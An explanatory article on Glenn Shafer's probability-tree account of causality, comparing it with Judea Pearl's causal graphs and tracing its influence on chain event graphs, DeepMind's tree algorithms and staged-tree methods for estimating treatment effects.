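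The statistician Paul Rosenbaum gave a medical example in his comment on Pearl's paper. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared patients with advanced cancer who had received vitamin C with untreated patients. They believed the two groups were close to random samples and concluded there was strong evidence that the vitamin prolonged survival. A randomised trial in 1985 found no such evidence. The trial had a definite cut just before patients were assigned to treatments, whereas Cameron and Pauling had to assume that their two groups started from similar situations. Rosenbaum argued that one diagram fitted both studies. Pearl answered that the diagram for the first study should include unmeasured factors that affect both treatment and survival, and that the effect of treatment cannot be calculated from that diagram.

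In Shafer's view, averages across a cut can also describe changes in expected values even where nature's regularities don't yield full probabilities. Path models, the systems of linear equations common in the social sciences, require only these changes in expected values, so he considered them more flexible than Pearl's graphs, although Pearl called his method nonparametric because it leaves the form of the equations open. In the book's preface, Shafer admitted that his chapter on measuring effects still had to be extended to the practical problems of designing experiments and observational studies.

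### Pearl's reply

Pearl thought Shafer took "intervention" too literally, to mean something that people do. Someone who draws a causal graph imagines interventions whether or not they are feasible. For example, anyone with a model of the moon and the tides can work out what would happen to the tides if the moon slowed down. Pearl meant such imagined changes to be local and "as delicate and incisive as theory will permit". They aren't limited to what current technology can do, which often has side effects.

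Pearl dealt with side effects more fully in his reply to the statistician David Freedman, who had raised a similar concern. He argued that to draw conclusions about a practical measure, one must assume that it affects only the mechanism that controls the variable in question. If every known method has side effects, the model should treat them as simultaneous interventions. Nets that also shade the oats would thus change the equation for yield as well as the one for birds. Pearl's framework could also handle, in principle, a measure that only reduced the number of birds, because an intervention can alter an equation without fixing the variable. But he added that no causal theory can deal with an intervention that disrupts every mechanism in unknown ways.

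Pearl considered this locality part of ordinary speech. When we say that a patient would have survived if he had taken a treatment, we ignore the possibility that he takes it and then shoots himself. Pearl also discussed characteristics that nobody can manipulate, such as age and sex. If nothing else in a model determines a person's age, there is no equation to delete, and the effect of age is an ordinary conditional probability. He argued that the relevant question in employment discrimination cases is how the employer's awareness of a person's sex affects salary, and that one can manipulate this awareness.

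Pearl wrote that structural equations, counterfactual statements and Shafer's trees all use the same type of hypothetical scenario. He found it clearer to imagine a deliberate act than an uncontrolled natural event. A comet that hit the moon and slowed it down, for example, might also affect the tides directly. He accepted that not every causal thought identifies an opportunity for human intervention. But he insisted that every causal thought depends on some notion of change, so a theory of causality must explain how people or nature can alter, replace or break mechanisms.

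### What remains in dispute

Shafer and Pearl agree on the probabilities when both frameworks apply. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, finds that the various definitions of intervention lead to mathematically consistent changes in probability. He notes that Shafer did not define interventions on his trees, but this is not a limitation of trees in general. Pearl pointed out that Robins had used event trees for a related model in 1986, and other researchers later wrote algorithms for interventions on trees.

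Pearl's reply answers the objection that nobody could fix the number of birds, since a question about their effect can make sense even if there is no practical way to control them. Pearl is less convincing when he says that trees use the same hypothetical scenarios. Shafer averages only over branches that are possible in nature's tree, and he leaves the tree unchanged. If farmers never fumigated poor soil, the tree would contain no situation that showed the result of doing so. Pearl's equation for yield would still give an answer, but observational data on fumigation and crops could not confirm it without further assumptions.

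Pearl's approach has the advantage that its equations directly cover the moon's effect on the tides. If nature can predict the moon's orbit with certainty, nature's tree contains no step at which the moon might slow down, so nothing in the tree corresponds to that effect. Shafer could describe it as a law that constrains nature's predictions, but not as the effect of a step.

As we saw, Shafer's girl-scout tree leaves open whether a campaign to enrol 90 percent of girls would lead more women to finish school. In a causal graph where scouting affects schooling, the intervention leaves the link between the two unchanged, so 70 percent of women would finish school. If the society caps the number of places in school, Pearl would have to say that the graph lacks a mechanism or that the campaign alters more than one. Both frameworks can therefore describe either outcome, but Pearl's definition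 of an intervention assumes that the other mechanisms stay the same, while Shafer treats this as a further conjecture about a changed society.

Rosenbaum had this kind of assumption in mind when he called Pearl's definition of a causal effect "an enormous web of assumptions". Pearl responded that scientists since Galileo have routinely expected reality to obey mathematical predictions. That defends using mathematics in general but gives no reason to expect the other mechanisms to stay the same in a particular case. His requirement that an intervention be local is a better answer, because it identifies what a researcher has to check.

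Shafer can accept Pearl's claim about change in his own sense. In *Causality and Responsibility*, Shafer (2000) says that my doing A causes B if nature could not predict B before I acted but can predict it if I do A. My action changes nature's predictions but leaves the mechanisms as they were. Shafer and Pearl disagree about whether causal claims must also cover changes to the mechanisms themselves. Shafer's narrower notion may be enough to explain what happened in a given society, but a government that plans to change the society needs something closer to Pearl's.

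### Practical strengths of graphs and trees

Graphs are far more compact than trees. If each of the seven variables in Pearl's crop example had only two values, a tree that branched on them in turn would have 127 branching points, each with its own probability. Pearl's graph would need only 23 probabilities, because each variable depends only on its parents. Shafer (1998), in *Causal Logic*, conceded that event trees are not modular enough to be convenient for a logic. He proposed a more abstract structure, the event space, which can relate situations to each other without a whole tree being drawn.

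Graphs also come with a calculus for working out which effects researchers can estimate from their data. One of Pearl's tests, the back-door criterion, shows whether adjusting for a set of variables is enough to estimate the effect of X on Y. None of the variables may be downstream of X, and together they must block every route between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Adjusting for a variable blocks any route through it, unless two arrows on the route meet head to head there. A route with a head-to-head meeting is already blocked, as long as the researcher adjusts for neither the variable where the arrows meet nor anything downstream of it. In the farming example, soil passes the test because the only route with an arrow into fumigation goes back through soil to the crop.

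Another of Pearl's results is harder to find by looking at a tree. Suppose that an unobserved gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. We can't adjust for the gene, but we may be able to measure tar in the lungs. Pearl showed that tar is enough if smoking affects cancer only through tar and the gene affects tar only through smoking. Let X be smoking, Z tar and Y cancer. Then

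P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(z | x) Σx′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The first factor is the effect of smoking on tar, and the inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, adjusted for smoking. In a tree, these are averages across two cuts, one just before smoking is settled and one just after. The tree explains what the formula means, but Pearl's calculus lets researchers derive it systematically from the diagram.

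Trees have the advantage when the order of events depends on what has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* treats variables as the basic building blocks, whereas Shafer uses steps, which can differ from one branch to another. In one of his trees, a boy named Dennis may forget to practise his saxophone. He is least likely to practise if his friend Alex comes over and the two then go to Alex's house, a step possible only on some branches.

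In another of Shafer's examples, a shopper wants wine, cheese and apples but has time for at most two shops. The greengrocer sells all three, the cheese shop sells cheese and wine, and the wine shop sells only wine. If the shopper visits both the cheese shop and the greengrocer's, the purchases at the first affect what is left to buy at the second, and either shop can come first. A single causal graph with one variable for each shop's purchases would therefore need arrows in both directions, forming a loop. One could instead use variables for the first and second stops, but the second would need a value for "none" when the shopper buys everything at the greengrocer's and goes home.

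## How statisticians and AI researchers received and used the book

Three researchers endorsed the book in its advance praise. Pearl, who had debated causal graphs with Shafer in 1995, wrote that Shafer "brilliantly reverses" statisticians' habit of treating causality as an annoying distraction. The statistician Philip Dawid welcomed a "refreshing new approach" built on a seemingly elementary device. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, thought the new foundation for probability was mathematically and philosophically solid. These endorsements are weak evidence of what the wider field thought, because publishers use such comments to sell books and Shafer's preface thanks both Pearl and Dawid for their help.

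### The reviews

In *The Statistician*, Shoesmith wrote that the book was full of fascinating ideas but "certainly not an easy read". It was hard to read because of the amount of new vocabulary and the many pages of definitions, propositions and proofs, though none of the mathematics was difficult. Readers also had a lot to get through before chapters 14 and 15, which Shafer had called the heart of the book. Shoesmith found it hard to set aside many years of thinking in terms of sample spaces, although Shafer had included over 100 pages of appendices to help with this. Shoesmith also described nature as an "omnipotent observer", but Shafer's nature only watches and cannot predict everything.

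Shoesmith expected the book to interest people working on the foundations of probability and people building probabilistic expert systems, programs that reason about uncertain evidence in a specialist field. Shafer had set out to write for the second group. In *Review of the Art of Causal Conjecture*, published in *AI Magazine*, Hand (1998) wrote that Shafer had drafted three chapters on computation in expert systems by 1992, then became distracted by probability trees and wrote a different book. Hand could easily see why, given the "power and breadth of the ideas".

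The philosopher Clark Glymour also reviewed the book in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, as did John Lemmer (1998) in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*. In 1999 Vern Walker published a 39-page essay on it in the law journal *Jurimetrics*.

Shafer wrote in the preface that mathematical statisticians would want a shorter treatment that went on to testing and estimation, and a detailed comparison with the account of causality developed by Donald Rubin and Paul Holland. In the Rubin-Holland account, every field or patient has one outcome that would occur with treatment and another that would occur without it. The effect of the treatment is the difference between the two, although only one of them happens. Shafer's tree need not contain such a pair of outcomes. The tree may give only a probability for the crop on a fumigated field, and then the effect of fumigating is a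 change in that probability.

Shafer thought philosophers would want to see how probability trees compared with theories based on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently. He thought computer scientists would want "less about interpretation and more about implementation", and much of the later work on trees has been about implementation.

### Merging the branches of a tree

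In statistics, the book most clearly influenced the chain event graph, a compact graph made by merging situations that have the same possible futures. Riccomagno and Smith (2007), in *The Causal Manipulation of Chain Event Graphs*, wrote that comments in Shafer's book had motivated them to develop these graphs as a model of causality.

Two situations in a probability tree are in the same *stage* if the next step has the same probabilities in both. They are in the same *position* if the entire trees below them match, including the probabilities at every step. The chain event graph turns each position into a single node, merges all the end points into one final node, and joins positions in the same stage with undirected lines. A tree with its stages marked, usually with colours, is called a *staged tree*.

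A position, unlike one of Shafer's situations, leaves out earlier history that does not affect what can happen next, so the graph can be much smaller than the tree.

In one example, the police hold a man they believe threw a brick through a kitchen window and stole some money. They may have to release him on a technicality. If they don't, it is still uncertain whether he was at the scene, whether he threw the brick, whether forensic scientists will find matching glass on his clothes, whether a witness will identify him, and whether a court will convict him. He could have thrown the brick only if he was there, and the court will convict him only if the witness identifies him. The chance of a glass match depends only on whether he was at the scene, but the chance of an identification also depends on whether he threw the brick.

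If the case goes ahead, the man either threw the brick, was there but didn't throw it, or was somewhere else. The two situations in which he was there are in the same stage, because the chance of a glass match is the same, but not in the same position, because the witness will later respond differently. Just before the verdict, the tree has twelve situations, because each of the three histories has two possible results for the glass and two for the witness. The chain event graph has only three nodes here. In two of them the witness has identified the man, one with a glass match and one without. In the third the witness has not identified him, and he will go free.

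A Bayes net could store the same probabilities, but its arrows would not show that a conviction requires an identification. It would also need artificial values for the glass and the witness when the police release the man.

### A back-door theorem for trees

Riccomagno and Smith define a manipulation as a change to the probabilities at chosen situations that leaves all the others unchanged. For instance, one could set the probabilities so that the witness identifies the man only when the glass matches. They warn that a calculation with the changed probabilities may not describe a real intervention. A calculation of what would happen if every such case went to court is reasonable if cases now fail to reach court because no judge is available, but it is almost certainly wrong if someone has been dropping the cases that looked too weak to convince a jury.

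They also proved a counterpart of Pearl's back-door theorem. Suppose that a manipulation forces every path through a set of positions W, and that a variable Z is settled before the paths get there. Then, under certain conditions,

P(Y = y after the manipulation) = Σ P(Y = y | W, Z = z) · P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. The main condition is, roughly, that for each value of Z the manipulation makes all the positions in W more likely by the same factor.

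In the police example, W could consist of the two positions where the witness has identified the man, and Z could be his history. Suppose the probabilities are as follows.

| History | Probability | Chance that the witness identifies him | Chance of conviction if identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threw the brick | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Was there but didn't throw it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Was somewhere else | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

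In ordinary cases, courts would convict 78 percent of the men whom witnesses identify. If someone forced the witness to identify the man whatever had happened, the probability of conviction would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.45, or about 70 percent. The figure is lower because forced identifications would include more men who had been elsewhere, whose clothes rarely carry matching glass.

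Z does not have to be one of the variables that researchers originally measured, and the manipulation can differ from branch to branch. In another of Riccomagno and Smith's examples, a university plans to pair students of the same ethnicity in campus flats and send all other students to lodgings in one town. To predict how many students will be satisfied, the university needs only three probabilities: that a student lives on campus, that a student in a matched pair is satisfied, and that a student lodging in that town is satisfied.

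Riccomagno and Smith advise against using chain event graphs where a Bayes net would be enough. Even after merging, the graph can have far more nodes than the problem has variables. The graph also requires a finite list of outcomes fixed in advance.

### Seeing, doing and imagining in DeepMind's algorithms

AI researchers were slower to take up probability trees. In *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020), Genewein, McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, remarked that their field had paid trees little attention. They wrote algorithms for conditioning on an observation, intervening, and answering counterfactual questions. All three start by finding the earliest situations at which it becomes certain whether an event happens. These situations form a cut, which the algorithms divide into those where the event becomes true and those where it becomes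 false.

The earlier example of farmers who fumigate rich or poor soil can show what each operation does.

*Conditioning* on fumigation removes every path on which the farmer doesn't fumigate and rescales the probabilities of the remaining paths so that they add up to one. This changes probabilities throughout the tree, including those of events before fumigation. The probability of rich soil rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because most fumigated fields have rich soil.

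*Intervening* changes only the situations just before the farmer decides. In each of these, the algorithm removes the branch without fumigation and rescales the probabilities of the remaining branches. The probability of rich soil stays at 0.5.

A counterfactual question combines the two. Suppose a farmer didn't fumigate and the crop failed. Would it have been good with fumigation? The algorithm first conditions on the facts, which lowers the probability of rich soil to 0.05/0.41, or about 0.12. It then imposes fumigation and restores the original probabilities for everything that comes later. With fumigation, a good crop has probability 0.7 on rich soil and 0.3 on poor soil, so the answer is about 35 percent. The calculation keeps what we have learned about events before the imagined change, but not what we have learned about later events.

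The answer therefore depends on where chance enters the tree. Suppose that each field's luck is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that the crop is good if this number is below the field's probability of a good crop. If the number is already fixed when the farmer decides, a failed crop is evidence of bad luck, and the field would have had the same luck if fumigated. Untreated fields with failed crops make up 41 percent of all fields, and those that fumigation would have saved make up 10 percent of all fields, so the answer falls to 10/41, or about 24 percent. Pearl's structural models put all the uncertainty at the beginning, as in this version. A tree can put it anywhere, so whoever draws the tree has to decide where. In nature's tree, its place would depend on when nature sees the field's luck.

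The DeepMind algorithms also work where the direction of causation varies. In the team's main example, Y affects Z if X = 0, and Z affects Y if X = 1. No single causal graph of these three variables can represent this, for the same reason that a graph cannot easily represent Shafer's shopper, who may visit either shop first. The order of operations also matters. The probability that X = 0 is 5/8 if one sets Y to 1 and then observes Z = 0, but 3/5 if one observes Z = 0 before setting Y.

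The algorithms' running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, but a full tree for 30 yes-or-no variables has over two billion nodes, and the algorithms don't exploit independence between variables to shorten the work. They also need the tree's probabilities as input. Genewein and colleagues offer no counterpart to the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for determining which effects researchers can estimate. Riccomagno and Smith's theorem does part of this for chain event graphs.

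### Did Shafer reduce causality to conditional independence?

Genewein and colleagues credit Shafer with the first treatment of causality based on probability trees, but say that, unlike Pearl, he considered causality "a side-effect entirely subsumed under conditional independence". This is hard to reconcile with the book. In his summary of it, Shafer says that if the observer is nature, "the steps in the tree are causes". Conditional independence is a property of a joint distribution, and the two trees for X1 and X2 had the same joint distribution but different causal relations. The DeepMind paper itself opens with three trees that share one joint distribution. In one X affects Y, in another Y affects X, and in the last neither affects the other.

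The remark is partly true. Shafer did not define interventions on trees, and his conditions for a causal graph imply conditional independence. But for Shafer, the independence follows from the causal structure.

Genewein and colleagues also trace interventions on events in trees to work by Ortega in 2015 and by Christiane Görgen and Jim Smith in 2016. In 2007, Riccomagno and Smith had already defined manipulations that force all paths through chosen positions.

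### Staged trees in 2025 and 2026

Statisticians now have software for fitting these models to data. *stCEG* (2025) presents a package that uses chain event graphs to model events across geographical areas, and illustrates it with homicide cases. Other recent work estimates treatment effects.

*Staged Event Trees for Transparent Treatment Effect Estimation* (Varando, Leonelli and colleagues, 2025) tested staged trees on simulated data with a known treatment effect. Each data set had six yes-or-no background variables, a treatment and an outcome. The samples ranged from 100 to 10,000 cases, with 20 repetitions for each setting. All the methods came closer to the true effect as the samples grew. Learning the stages from the data was about as accurate as learning a causal graph. It was also about as accurate as estimating every branch probability separately, so merging situations into stages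 brought no clear gain.

The stronger argument for staged trees is that people can read them. One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical programme to prevent falls among elderly people. The tree shows at a glance that all high-risk patients referred to a clinic receive the treatment, so this group contains no untreated patients for comparison.

Varando and colleagues also analysed real data on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for measuring heart function whose effectiveness doctors dispute. When they averaged over patients' background characteristics, they estimated that the procedure changed the probability of the outcome by −0.025, with a 95 percent interval from −0.083 to 0.005. When they grouped patients by their probability of having the procedure, the estimate was −0.072, with an interval from −0.107 to −0.029, so only this second method gave an effect statistically distinguishable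 from zero.

Another difficulty is that a researcher who picks one tree and treats it as correct will be overconfident. *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* (Cremaschi, Leonelli and Varando, 2025) addresses this by sampling many plausible trees, with a preference for simple ones, and computing the treatment effect in each. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about both the tree and its probabilities.

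Learning the stages means deciding which situations have similar enough probabilities to count as alike. *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (Shoaib, Riccomagno and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 4,800 simulated data sets with 5 to 11 variables. The measure that worked best for the computing time it took was half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the measure is 0.3 for the sets (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Combined with a standard method for grouping similar items, it performed about as well as a step-by-step search for the best merger, which was too slow for 9 or more variables.

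These trees can look like Shafer's but mean something different. Shoaib and colleagues state that their trees unfold in "a conceptual, not temporal, order". Such a tree could put salary before sex and schooling, which nature's tree could not. Varando and colleagues do need a causal order to estimate effects, but they assume that order. They also assume their background variables are enough to make treated and untreated patients comparable. The stages an algorithm finds are regularities in a joint distribution, and reading them as regularities in nature's tree is a further conjecture.

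### Where Shafer took the idea

Shafer moved away from trees as the basic structure. In an event tree, the branches below a situation must exclude one another, cover everything that can happen next, and each remain possible whatever else has happened. *The logic of events* (2000), which Shafer wrote with Peter Gillett and Richard Scherl, gives axioms for his more abstract alternative, the event space, whose events can differ in both timing and detail. In an event space one can state, for example, that dropping out of college requires having gone to college, without listing everything else a student might do. The axioms are also suited to direct use in computer logic systems.

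In *Causality and Responsibility*, Shafer applied his view to the law. The traditional legal notion of a necessary and sufficient cause creates a problem for lawsuits over toxic pollution, because chance seems to determine who falls ill. Suppose pollution raises the risk of a cancer from 1 to 2 percent among 100,000 people. No patient can show that the pollution made the illness inevitable, or that the illness would not have occurred without it. But if the cases are independent, a total of more than 1,500 is practically certain with the pollution and practically impossible without it. The pollution is therefore very nearly a necessary and sufficient cause of the harm to the group. Shafer concludes that such lawsuits should be class actions, brought on behalf of everyone affected.

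Shafer defines "practically impossible" in terms of gambling. He developed this approach with the mathematician Vladimir Vovk in *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game* (2001), which he sees as deepening the analysis in *The Art of Causal Conjecture*. In game-theoretic probability, an event has a probability of at most 1 percent if a gambler who starts with $1 and never risks going into debt has a strategy that yields at least $100 whenever the event happens. Calling an event practically impossible means saying that no such strategy will make the gambler rich. The definition works even if only some of the steps have odds, so Nature would not need a probability for what Shafer decides to feed his cow.
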